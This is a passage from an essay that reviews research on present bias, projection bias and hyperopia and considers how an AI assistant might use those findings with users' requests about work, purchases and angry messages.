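The bundling experiments did not involve AI assistants, so any effect an assistant has on personal rules is a prediction from the models. The most obvious effect is on memory. A user who has forgotten earlier lapses can tell themselves that tonight is an exception, but not if the assistant points out that they cancelled four of the last six Mondays. A record that includes reasons would be fairer and might do less harm, because the user could see that they had a fever on two of those four evenings. The assistant should note the reason at the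 time, since the user may later remember it as better than it was.

An assistant can also influence what counts as a lapse. Suppose the user writes only an outline on Monday evening. If the assistant agrees that this counts, it may save the rule on a bad evening, but if it agrees every week, the rule becomes "I write an outline on Mondays." It would be better to settle on Sunday whether an outline counts, along with the list of exceptions.

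Excuses are a bigger danger. People have always been able to invent reasons why tonight is different, but an assistant can produce a persuasive one on request and put it in a polite message to the colleague. If the user accepts the excuse, skipping tonight seems to be little evidence of what will happen next Monday, even though the assistant will be just as good at finding excuses next week. As a result, p falls below 0.29 and the user doesn't write the report.

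An assistant can usefully ask whether the reason would apply on most Mondays. "I'm tired after work" probably would, unlike "My child has a fever," so accepting it once means accepting it nearly every week. The assistant can ask this without accusing the user, and it can still send the message if the user wants it sent.

An assistant could avoid the problem by refusing to cancel the report, if the user had asked it on Sunday to refuse. The report would get written, but the user would learn little about whether they could have managed without help. If Bénabou and Tirole's model is right, that is a loss for someone who is building confidence that they can keep a rule. Someone who has broken the same rule for months and no longer expects to keep it loses less, and so has a better case for asking the assistant to be strict.

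## How strong present bias is and where it shows

The examples so far have used values of β between 0.5 and 0.8, mostly because they make the arithmetic easy. In the Monday report example, with 6 units of effort and 8 of benefit, a user drops the report only if their β is below 0.75, and it isn't obvious that most people are that biased. Economists have estimated β in dozens of experiments, and their estimates depend heavily on what they ask people to choose between.

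### Why choices about money mislead

To estimate β, a researcher has to separate it from δ, the steady part of discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, explain that this requires comparing two kinds of choice. A choice between now and later depends on both β and δ, while a choice between two future dates depends only on δ because β reduces the value of both options equally, so the difference between them gives β.

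Most older experiments used money. A typical one asked people what sum today would be as good as $50 in a month, and then what sum in a month would be as good as $50 in two months. If the first sum was lower, the researchers counted that as present bias.

But β applies to the moment when people enjoy or suffer something, which need not be the moment when they receive money. Suppose a researcher offers $50 today or $55 in a month to someone who wants a $50 dinner tonight. With a credit card that charges 2 per cent a month, they can choose the $55, put the dinner on the card and repay $51. They eat tonight and end up $4 ahead. Anyone with such a card should choose the $55, however strong their present bias, so researchers can learn almost nothing about β from the choice. Cohen, Ericson, Laibson and colleagues (2020) discuss this objection in their review *Measuring Time Preferences*.

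People may also prefer money today because they doubt that the researcher will pay them later, or because collecting a later payment is a nuisance. Some researchers deal with this by delaying both payments. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that if present bias applies only to the present, the delay also removes the bias the experiment was supposed to measure.

### Measuring effort instead

People can't borrow or save tedious work, so it makes a better test of present bias than money does. In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study. The work was transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each task took just under a minute. In the first week, participants divided a batch of tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, they divided the batch again without seeing their earlier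 answers. A random draw then picked one of their allocations for them to carry out. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in week seven, so the choice affected only when they worked.

The 80 participants in the main analysis allocated an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they chose a week ahead and 24.1 when they chose on the day. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β for effort at 0.888. The same people also divided sums of money between dates, and β for money was 0.974. Using only choices with a three-week delay, the researchers estimated it at 0.988, too close to 1 to count as evidence of present bias.

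Getting from tasks to β requires an assumption about how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. The researchers assumed that doing e tasks in a day costs (e + 10)^γ, where the 10 stands for some compulsory tasks, and they estimated γ at about 1.59. If tasks swap one for one and δ = 1, a person choosing on the day divides them so that

(tasks today + 10) / (tasks next week + 10) = β^(1/(γ − 1))

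With β = 1, people split 50 tasks evenly between today and next week. With β = 0.888, the average in this experiment, they do about 21.5 today and leave 28.5 for next week. They therefore postpone three or four tasks, or about three minutes of work.

In the money studies, participants discounted future money at between 40 and 140 per cent a year, which makes little sense for anyone who can borrow at ordinary rates. They apparently weren't basing their choices on credit-card interest either, and O'Donoghue and Rabin say it is an open question how such people are deciding.

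Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, offered 100 participants various wages for transcription and asked how many tasks they wanted to do immediately and on several future dates. People chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83. That pattern fits the beta-delta model better than hyperbolic discounting, under which people would also choose less work for next week than for next month.

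Augenblick and Rabin also compared how much work participants predicted they would choose with how much they chose when the time came. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, people understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 who understood that little of their bias would expect their future self to have a β of about 0.97 or 0.98, and so would plan almost as if they had no present bias.

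These experiments may understate the bias. In the Berkeley study, each same-day choice had only a 9 per cent chance of being the one that counted, so its consequence was immediate but far from certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and included a choice whose consequence was both immediate and certain. He found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. This is one experiment in a job market paper and needs repeating, but it may be the closer match for assistants, because a user who asks one to cancel tonight's work is usually certain that it will.

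### What the averages say

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles whose experiments, like the Berkeley study, let people divide a total between two dates. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) also included other methods, such as asking people to pick one of two payments from a list. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) extended that work to 86 studies.

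| Meta-analysis | Average β for money | Average β for other things |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.91 (effort only) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 0.82, or 0.87 after correction for selective reporting | 0.66 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 0.94 after correction | 0.75 |

The low present bias for money found in 2021 is due in good part to method. When Cheung and colleagues looked only at studies that let people divide a total, they also got a β of 0.98. In the 2025 version, present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards, such as things people consume. A single β for "non-monetary rewards" therefore misses a difference that matters to an assistant, since people seem to be more biased about a snack than about an hour's work.

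Selective reporting could make present bias look stronger than it is. Imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions, so if they mostly report strong present bias, researchers have probably left some contrary results unpublished. Imai and colleagues found signs of this, especially for effort, where they had only 24 estimates from nine studies. One of their corrections moved β for effort to 0.99, which would leave almost no bias, while two others gave 0.90 and 0.93. Cheung and colleagues, in 2025, found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards, although that category mixes effort with food and health. Some present bias about effort is probably real, but the estimates of β are not reliable to two decimal places.

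Present bias also seems to weaken quickly as outcomes move further into the future. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours reduced it substantially. If the same is true of what people report, a user asked at lunchtime on Monday about that evening may answer much as they would have on Sunday.

### How much people differ

In the Berkeley data, the average β for effort was 0.91, but individual estimates varied, with a standard deviation of 0.20. About 56 per cent of participants had an estimated β below 0.99, while 29 per cent took on more work when the day came than they had planned. The average therefore seems to reflect neither a slight bias in everyone nor a strong bias in a minority. Some of the spread is measurement error, because each person made only a limited number of choices.

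The participants were also unusual in having signed up to do dull work for seven weeks before being paid, and Augenblick and colleagues suspect that they were more patient than most people. In their 2021 analysis of money experiments, Cheung and colleagues found stronger bias among adults in general than among university students. They also found lower values of β in schools and workplaces than in laboratories, perhaps because people who turn up to a laboratory on time have fewer problems with self-control.

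A person's β doesn't seem to be a fixed trait, so an assistant probably can't learn it from how they spend money and apply it to how they work. In the Berkeley study, people's β for money and their β for effort were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). With data from all six weeks, people whom the researchers classed as biased about money were somewhat more likely to be biased about effort (a correlation of 0.24), but the measured values of β were still unrelated.

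Cheung, Tymula and Wang, by contrast, found present bias for both food and money among 697 low-income high school students in China. When dividing food and money between dates, the students took 4.2 per cent more food and 7 per cent more money on the sooner date if they decided on that day than if they decided in advance. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the same researchers put the correlation between the two biases at 0.60. The money measure predicted drinking, smoking and school results better than the food measure did. One possible reason is that poor teenagers have few savings and little credit, so the date they receive money is close to the date when they can spend it.

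Evidence is mixed on whether a person's β stays stable, even over a few weeks. In the Berkeley study, people who had postponed more work in the second week were more likely to ask in the fourth week for their earlier choices to count, so the measure had captured something that persisted. But the average gap between planned and chosen work fell from 2.5 tasks in the first three weeks to about 0.7 in the next three. People may have got used to the work or learned what they would choose.

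O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against explaining too much with β. They think differences in how much people smoke, for example, have more to do with how much they like cigarettes, what cigarettes cost and whether their friends smoked than with β. The same caution applies to reports. A user who cancels more often than another may have a stronger dislike of writing.

### Present bias and changes of plan

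Researchers can look for present bias in two ways, and the results need not agree. They can ask a person today about both near and distant dates, or they can ask in advance and then ask again when the day arrives. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that the standard model bundles together:

- Choices are stationary if a person who is asked today chooses the same way between today and next week as between four weeks' time and five weeks' time.
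- They are time-consistent if, four weeks later, the person still wants what they chose in advance.
- They are time-invariant if the person's way of choosing between now and next week is the same in February as it was in January.

Any two of these imply the third. But if someone's tastes or circumstances change over the month, their choices can be stationary without being consistent, or consistent without being stationary. Suppose a user says in January that they would put off an hour of filing today but not an hour of filing in four weeks. That looks like present bias, yet they may do the February filing as planned because the month turns out to be quiet. Another user might show no bias in January but drop the plan in February because work has become hectic.

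At least half of Halevy's participants were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the people who changed their choices had stationary preferences, so present bias could not explain why they changed. He paid participants in money, so the earlier objections apply to his numbers, but the distinction between time consistency and stationarity doesn't depend on those numbers.

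This is a reason for an assistant to be suspicious of questionnaires. Asking users a few "today or next month" questions at sign-up would test whether their choices are stationary, but the Monday problem is about whether they keep to a plan. The Berkeley effort figures are more relevant because they compare what people chose in advance with what the same people chose on the day. Even that difference could partly reflect ordinary optimism about how quiet next week will be.

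### Phones and payday loans

Field studies use choices that people make anyway, for much higher stakes. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some participants to cut their use temporarily and gave some an app that let them limit their future screen time. People who could set limits used social media substantially less, which suggests that they ordinarily used it more than they wanted to in advance. The researchers estimate from a model that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Use also stayed lower after the payments ended, so habit contributed too. An assistant that treated every long evening on a phone as a new lapse in self-control would miss the role of habit.

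The participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which matches the direction of the result in the transcription experiment, but payday borrowers look much better informed. Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked customers of a large American payday lender how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. Their average estimate was 70 per cent, and 74 per cent actually did. The least experienced quarter of borrowers were too optimistic, while the rest were right on average. The researchers also surveyed experts, who had expected the average borrower to be far too optimistic.

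These borrowers were present-biased even though they knew about the problem. They were willing to pay a premium for a reward they would receive only if they avoided further loans, which makes sense if they expected to be tempted and wanted a reason to resist.

Experience probably explains the contrast with transcription. Someone taking out a tenth payday loan has already made the same decision nine times, whereas few people have transcribed for wages before. O'Donoghue and Rabin caution that researchers rarely have data clean enough to measure naivety precisely, so the difference between the two studies may be smaller than it looks. Still, the contrast gives an assistant some reason to trust a person's forecast about a familiar temptation more than one about a new kind of work.

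### Using AI to skip the work

An AI assistant can itself be the temptation. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which high-school students in Turkey had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm.

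The students saved effort at the time and were worse off later, but this doesn't establish present bias, because the researchers didn't ask them beforehand how much help they wanted. Some may have thought they were learning, and others may never have planned to learn the material. A proper test would use Augenblick and Rabin's design. Researchers would ask students on Sunday how much of Thursday's essay they want an AI to write and how much they predict they will ask it to write on Thursday, then record what the students request that day.

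The beta-delta model predicts that a capable assistant will cause more plans to fail even if nobody's β changes. Suppose writing the Monday report takes 6 units of effort and later brings 8 of benefit, while having the assistant write a mediocre version takes 1 unit of effort to check and later brings 2.5. On Sunday the user prefers to write it themselves, since 8 − 6 = 2 is more than 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. On Monday a user with β = 0.8 values writing it themselves at −6 + 6.4 = 0.4 and the assistant's version at −1 + 2 = 1, so they hand over the writing. Without the assistant, they would have written the report as planned.

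People now abandon the plan if their β is below about 0.91, whereas before it had to be below 0.75. Most average estimates of β for effort fall between those two numbers.

### What to presume about an unknown user

An assistant should presume very little present bias in a user's choices about money. The average β for these choices is close to 1, and a user who wants a payment sooner than planned may have a bill to pay. The assistant can presume somewhat more bias when a user has no savings or credit, as with the Chinese students, but such a user is also more likely to need the money.

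It is reasonable to assume a modest present bias for work, but that would explain abandoning a task only when its benefit barely exceeds its effort. At β = 0.89, a person abandons a planned task on the day only if its benefit is less than about 1.12 times the effort. At 0.83, the limit is 1.2 times. The report's benefit is 1.33 times its effort, so a typical participant in these experiments would have written it. If a user the assistant doesn't know cancels a report that was clearly worth writing, the assistant should first consider that something has changed, or that the evening's work is harder than the user expected. The user may also have an unusually low β. If the Berkeley estimates followed a bell curve, about a fifth of people would have a β below 0.75, low enough to abandon the report, though measurement error accounts for some of them.

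An assistant has more reason to presume present bias when a request involves food, social media or other immediate pleasures, because the average β seems to be lower for things people consume than for work. Even then, an average is weak grounds for overriding anyone's request. It better supports asking people what they want before the choice is immediate, and mentioning their earlier plan when the request comes.

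The experiments involved a few minutes or an hour of dull work, usually with nobody waiting for the result, so their findings may not apply well to a tired user writing a report for a colleague in the evening. After several Mondays, the assistant will have better evidence from its record of what this user wanted in advance and what they asked for on the day, for the same kind of work.

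## Requests made in a hot state

The beta-delta model makes the same prediction about Monday's user whether they are rested, hungry or furious with the colleague waiting for the report, even though these states affect what people ask for. They also lead to a mistake that present bias does not explain. People may misjudge what they will want in a different state, whether they are angry now and will later calm down or are calm now and will later be angry.

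### Hunger, anger, craving and fear

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) uses the term "visceral factors" for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug cravings, and moods and emotions such as anger and fear. Each feels good or bad in itself and changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. These states usually change much faster than tastes do.

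Loewenstein thinks people handle mild states reasonably well. Someone who is a little sleepy, for example, leaves work early and catches up on rest. Self-control problems appear at intermediate intensity, and at the highest intensity people hardly decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. An assistant therefore has no reason to doubt a request just because the user sounds mildly annoyed.

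Intense states narrow a person's attention to whatever would relieve the feeling, and make the person more short-sighted and selfish. Salespeople exploit this by insisting an offer is about to expire, presumably because they know the customer's enthusiasm will fade.

Loewenstein offers this account as an alternative to hyperbolic discounting, which can't easily explain why the smell of baking from a cookie shop makes people impulsive. The wait for a cookie is just as short without the smell. He also expects a hungry person to be impatient for food but no more impatient than usual for money. That seems too strong. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which some participants fasted for ten hours and others ate within two hours of the test. Both groups then made choices such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. Hunger made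 people more impatient for food, and about a quarter of the effect carried over to other rewards.

People also find it hard to imagine being in a different state from their current one, whether they are "hot" (aroused) or "cold" (calm). This is called the hot-cold empathy gap.

### Predicting tomorrow's tastes from today's

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the empathy gap into a formula. They argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. This is projection bias. Suppose a person in state s′ today predicts how much they will enjoy c when they are in state s:

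predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

The prediction is a weighted average of what they will really feel and what they would feel today, with weight a on today's feelings. They predict correctly if a is 0 and expect their tastes not to change if a is 1.

Suppose a user who has missed lunch asks an assistant at five o'clock to order a tray of pastries for a meeting straight after lunch the next day. The tray is worth 12 to them when they are hungry and 4 when they are full, and they will pay a price equivalent to 6 on delivery. With a = 0.4, they predict a value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2, so they place the order and lose 6 − 4 = 2. They would make the same mistake with any a above 0.25.

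A full person can make the opposite mistake. After lunch, the same user considers ordering the tray for the next evening, when they will be hungry. They predict it will be worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 to them, so at a price of 10 they don't order, although it would have been worth 12.

Present bias would cause neither mistake, because the food and the payment are both in the future. A present-biased user predicts their future tastes correctly but gives them too little weight, whereas a user with projection bias mispredicts those tastes but gives the prediction the right weight.

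Sophisticated people know about their present bias and still give in to it, but nobody can knowingly mispredict their own tastes, because they would correct the prediction. People can still know that they tend to shop badly when hungry, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest this is why they advise one another never to shop on an empty stomach.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered at work a week later. The choices were apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. The researchers asked people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and told them at which of those two times the snack would arrive. A week later the researchers came back and, without mentioning the earlier choice, let people pick any snack they wanted.

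| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy snack, chosen in advance | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The figures for the day itself follow from the shares of each group who switched.

Read and van Leeuwen found that people choosing a snack in advance allowed for how hungry they would be when it came, but not enough. Among those who would be full by then, 42 per cent of people who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full. Among those who would be hungry, people who were full when they chose were 22 percentage points less likely to pick something unhealthy than those who were hungry. There was no reliable difference in size between the two gaps.

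Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices people made for the state they were already in as their true tastes. If we also use these percentages as a rough measure of utility, a is about 0.31 for people who were hungry when they chose (16/52) and 0.42 for people who were full (22/52).

In the final column, people who were full both times did not have to imagine being hungry, yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 70 per cent when they could eat it immediately. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this 44-point rise to present bias, compared with 16 points from projecting hunger. An assistant that took snack orders after lunch would avoid the error about hunger, but many users who ordered fruit would still ask for chocolate when the snack arrived.

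### Buying on the wrong day

*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tests for the same error in orders of cold-weather items. If customers predicted their tastes correctly, the temperature on the day they ordered a winter coat should not affect whether they kept it. But a 30°F drop in that day's temperature raised the probability of a return by about 4 per cent. The effect is small, but as projection bias predicts, people buy some things on very cold days that they later decide they don't want.

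Busse, Pope, Pope and Silva-Risso (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, studied more than 40 million vehicle sales. They found that the weather on the day strongly affected whether buyers chose a convertible or a four-wheel drive, and that ordinary explanations could not fully account for the effect. They don't claim that projection bias is the only possible cause. A sunny day may draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof, even if the buyer knows how often it will rain. Waiting for more typical weather would help in either case.

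Such errors might seem to cancel out, because people undervalue things on dull days as well as overvaluing them on exciting ones. Loewenstein and colleagues explain why they don't. Suppose something lasts D days, is worth m on an average day and m₁ on the day of purchase, and costs P. A buyer with projection bias sees its net value as

D × m + a × D × (m₁ − m) − P

Say a user is looking at a $100 keyboard at midnight. It will last 50 days, and having it is worth $1.60 on an average day but feels worth $4 tonight. Its true value is $80, so buying it loses $20. With a = 0.4, the user expects a gain of $80 + $48 − $100 = $28 and buys it.

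A user who turns down a purchase on a less enthusiastic night can still make it the night after. A purchase is harder to reverse than a refusal, so one enthusiastic night is enough for the user to end up with the item. An assistant that can buy things at any hour gives the user more chances to buy while enthusiastic.

### When the calm self is wrong

Calm people also make serious mistakes about what they will want, so these examples of bad purchases are not a reason to trust every calm decision. Loewenstein and colleagues report that among high-school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day, 15 per cent thought they might be smoking in five years, and 42 per cent were. Some of that gap may be overconfidence about willpower. They also cite a survey in which 10 per cent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared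 with 42 per cent of cancer patients. The two groups contained different people, so the survey doesn't prove that anyone's wishes changed, but it is a reason to worry about instructions that people write while healthy.

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked the same women before, during and after labour about their wishes for anaesthesia during childbirth. Before labour, most wanted to avoid it. Most of these women changed their minds during labour, then changed back afterwards. Loewenstein points out that none of the women switched before labour began, and that women who had given birth before switched too.

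He considers this evidence against hyperbolic discounting, which predicts that some women would switch as the date approached. It is weaker evidence against the beta-delta model, in which people switch only once the pain is immediate, as these women did. Experienced mothers also changed their minds, which suggests that women were not just discovering how much labour hurts, though one labour can be much worse than another.

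The earlier wish deserves some weight because the women held it both before and after labour, and they will remember the birth for years. But both times they were judging pain they weren't feeling. Loewenstein proposes that people gradually forget how strongly a visceral state affected them. If he is right, the two calm judgements may share the same mistake, so their agreement shouldn't give them extra weight. A woman in labour knows best how bad the pain is, but may underestimate how much she will later care about having given birth as she planned. We can't tell from the changes of mind alone which choice would have left her better off.

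Calm judgements can also favour pain relief. A review of interview research, *Women's experiences of pharmacological and non-pharmacological pain relief methods for labour*, found that some women decided during pregnancy to have an epidural. Some did so because an earlier labour without medication had gone badly, so they were using what they had learned in the hot state to correct their plan.

*The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (Burcher, 2013) describes birth plans as a form of Ulysses contract, an attempt to bind oneself before entering a state that may impair one's judgement. Burcher accepts that labour can reduce a woman's ability to make and communicate decisions, but argues that a clear choice she makes during labour should override what she decided earlier. In a later article, Burcher adds that women must be free to change their minds because nobody can foresee the course of a labour,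 a reason that doesn't depend on who judges pain better. Burcher therefore argues that a birth plan should record aspirations for doctors to respect and discuss.

That argument is strongest when the request concerns the person's own body and pain they are feeling now. It is weaker for a midnight request for a keyboard that the user will own for weeks.

Much of the preparation for deciding on an epidural can happen before labour, even if the final decision belongs to the woman in labour. *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* reports interviews with 14 women who had epidurals. Pain, tiredness and the imminent procedure made the information they received during labour less useful. An assistant could similarly go through the options while a user is calm and leave the choice for later.

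### What a delay can repair

If a user asks an assistant at eleven at night to send a furious message to a colleague, the assistant can offer to save it and ask again in the morning. The user will mostly be calm when living with the consequences, so at night they have to predict what they will want when calm. By morning they are calm and already know. In the formula, the current state s′ now equals the future state s, so the error disappears whatever the value of a.

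A delay has to end when the user is no longer in a hot state. If an assistant holds a midnight purchase for 24 hours, it will ask the user again at midnight, when they may be just as tired and enthusiastic as before. Asking at nine in the morning would be sooner and more useful.

Cooling-off laws let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days. Loewenstein and colleagues think these laws may also discourage sellers from stirring up enthusiasm, since returns cost the seller money. But a waiting period before a purchase protects customers better than a right to return it, because people become attached to what they own and don't foresee how much. In one experiment, people without a coffee mug offered $1.85 for one on average and guessed that owners would want $4.39, but the owners wanted $6.37. A user who says "I can always send it back" may also be underestimating how attached they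 will become, so the assistant would do better to hold the order until morning.

Delay also carries a risk, because the user, once calm, may underrate how badly the colleague behaved, much as the full office workers underrated their later hunger. If the colleague had blamed the user for someone else's mistake for the third time, the complaint may well deserve sending. The assistant should therefore keep the draft with a note of what happened, so that the user can soften the tone without forgetting the reason for writing. The assistant also can't be sure that the user is in a hot state, since it has only the wording and the time of night to go on, and people sometimes write angry messages deliberately.

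A panic sale is harder to judge. Suppose share prices fall by a fifth and a user asks the assistant to sell their retirement fund. If they won't need the money for twenty years, today's fear is a poor guide to what they will want later, and waiting a day or two will usually make little difference. If they need the money next week, or have borrowed to invest, waiting could be very expensive.

The delay also can't settle whether the fund was too risky for the user to begin with. They chose it when they were calm, and may have underestimated how frightening a large fall would be. Someone who panics in every downturn might be better off with a safer fund, even if selling today is a mistake. The assistant could raise this a few weeks later, while the user still remembers the fall.

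Some needs last only as long as the hot state. A user in severe pain who asks for the nearest open pharmacy gains nothing from being asked about it the next morning. Delay also does little to correct present bias unless the earlier answer is binding. Read and van Leeuwen's participants made two choices a week apart. Depending on the group, between 62 and 82 per cent of those who first picked fruit switched to something unhealthy when they could eat it straight away.

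Users may not learn to correct these errors on their own. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which buyers' agents at first offered owners too little because they underestimated how attached the owners were to their possessions. Over five rounds the agents learned to offer more, but when the researchers switched to a new object of similar value, the agents started too low again. A user who learns not to buy musical instruments at midnight may likewise make the same mistake with a tent. An assistant with a record of past orders could point out that the user sent back four of the last five things they bought after midnight, whatever they were.

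## Too much self-control and the regret that follows

Some people have the opposite problem to the user who cancels the Monday report. They habitually show too much self-control and forgo pleasures they later wish they had taken. This habit is called hyperopia, which is also the medical term for long-sightedness.

In the beta-delta model, a person with too much self-control has a β above 1. Suppose a user agrees on Wednesday to go out with friends on Friday. The enjoyment on Friday is worth 6, and the tiredness and lost work on Saturday are worth −5. With δ = 1 and β = 1.3, the evening is worth 1.3 × (6 − 5) = 1.3 on Wednesday, so they accept. On Friday it is worth 6 − 1.3 × 5 = −0.5, so they ask the assistant to cancel, although the evening is worth 1 on balance. With these values, anyone with a β above 1.2 would do the same.

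This user also overworks. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort today and brings 5 units of benefit tomorrow. They would never plan to do it, but on the day they value the benefit at 6.5, so the task seems worth −6 + 6.5 = 0.5 and they stay late to do it.

Here the user's plan favours pleasure, but their request favours work. An assistant that assumes the long-run self always wants to work would cancel the evening without comment. Some participants in the Berkeley transcription experiment may have been like this user, since they took on more work on the day than they had planned.

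### Choosing a massage over more money

People who know they are hyperopic should sometimes commit themselves to having fun. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, tested this on travellers waiting at an airport. Before a lottery draw, the travellers chose whether they would want a luxury or at least its value in cash if they won. Cash can buy the luxury, so most people should prefer cash. Across 15 such choices, a median of 24 per cent picked the luxury.

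Some people will choose any prize over cash for odd reasons, so Kivetz and Simonson compared luxuries with necessities. When people could have $80 in cash or a $70 massage or facial, 25 per cent chose the massage or facial. Only 9 per cent chose $70 of grocery credit over the same cash. Yet when the choice was between the groceries and the massage, 63 per cent took the groceries. This makes sense if people expect to spend cash on necessities anyway, so they don't need to commit themselves to buying groceries.

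Female travellers entering a real lottery chose between an $80 spa treatment and $85 in cash as their prize. Eighteen per cent chose the spa when the draw was a week away, and 36 per cent did when it was 14 weeks away. Other travellers made the same choice hypothetically and explained it in writing. Of the 40 who chose the spa, 83 per cent said they wanted to make sure they enjoyed the prize instead of spending the money on necessities. One wrote, "If I took the cash, it would end up going into the rent."

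These results don't show that hyperopia is typical. Most people took the cash in every version, and Kivetz and Simonson say that many consumers overspend on luxuries. The one-week and 14-week groups also contained different women, so the researchers didn't observe anyone changing her mind. And the woman who mentioned her rent may have needed the money for it.

A β above 1 doesn't explain the effect of the delay either, because both draws were in the future. Kivetz and Simonson think a luxury is easier to choose when giving up the money feels less real, and another of their results, which has nothing to do with time, supports this. In a hypothetical sweepstake, 13 per cent chose a European holiday over slightly more cash when the odds of winning were one in 50, compared with 36 per cent when the odds were one in a million.

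### Guilt, and a trait separate from self-control

Guilt could produce the same refusal on Friday. Suppose the user has β = 1, but guilt about going out would take 1.5 off the evening's value. The total is then 6 − 1.5 − 5 = −0.5, as before. But the two cases call for different help. A user with β = 1.3 gains 1 by going, while one who would feel guilty all evening is better off at home unless the assistant can ease the guilt, perhaps by pointing out that they have already finished the week's work.

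In *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, Haws and Poynor (2008) developed a measure of hyperopia, or aversion to indulgence. In three studies, they found that hyperopia was distinct from high self-control. This finding fits poorly with the beta-delta description, which puts people who give in too easily and people who hold back too much at opposite ends of one scale. An assistant therefore shouldn't conclude that a user is hyperopic just because they finish their reports on time. Haws and Poynor also found that changing how abstractly a luxury was described could make it more appealing to hyperopic people.

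Hietanen (2025), in *A Motivational Approach to Hyperopia*, surveyed 439 Finnish university students. Those with fragile self-esteem tended to be more hyperopic, while those who felt more connected to their future selves tended to be less so. If hyperopia came from caring too much about the future self, we would expect students who felt more connected to that self to be more hyperopic. The study is a master's thesis and reports only correlations, but it suggests that some people who turn down pleasures are worried about how they or others see them now.

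### Pleasures put off until they expire

People also miss pleasures that they feel no guilt about. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, studied treats that people meant to have but kept postponing. They gave 64 students certificates for a café, half valid for three weeks and half for two months. Ten of the 32 students with three-week certificates used them, compared with two of the 32 with two-month certificates. Both figures were far below what people had predicted, and they had expected the longer deadline to help. A summary of the research, *#80 Someday Never Comes*, reports that people visiting a city for two weeks saw more of its sights, on average, than people who had lived there for a year.

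Shu and Gneezy explain the delay by people's expectation that they will have more time later, which is a mistaken forecast rather than too much self-control. Present bias can also make people put off a pleasure that takes some trouble to arrange. Booking a restaurant for Saturday is a nuisance today and brings no enjoyment until Saturday, so a user with a β below 1 may put it off every day, just as they would a report.

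People seem especially likely to put off using things they consider special. The UCLA Anderson Review describes later work by Shu and Marissa Sharif in which people who had labelled something as special waited too long for the right occasion to use it.

An assistant can help without knowing the cause. If a user mentions a voucher that is valid until December, the assistant can offer to book a table for this week. The experiment with certificates suggests that a nearer date is more useful than a reminder that plenty of time is left.

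### Regret after a week and after five years

The main evidence that hyperopia is a mistake comes from regret. *Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) argues that people increasingly regret choosing virtue over pleasure as time passes, because guilt about indulgence fades while the feeling of having missed out grows.

In one of the tests, described in a working-paper version, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week, others one from at least five years earlier. The participants then rated their regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

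| What the person chose | Regret about last week | Regret about five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Average guilt about choosing pleasure was 3.4 for recent choices and 1.7 for old ones. The feeling of having missed out by working was 2.9 for recent choices and 4.3 for old ones.

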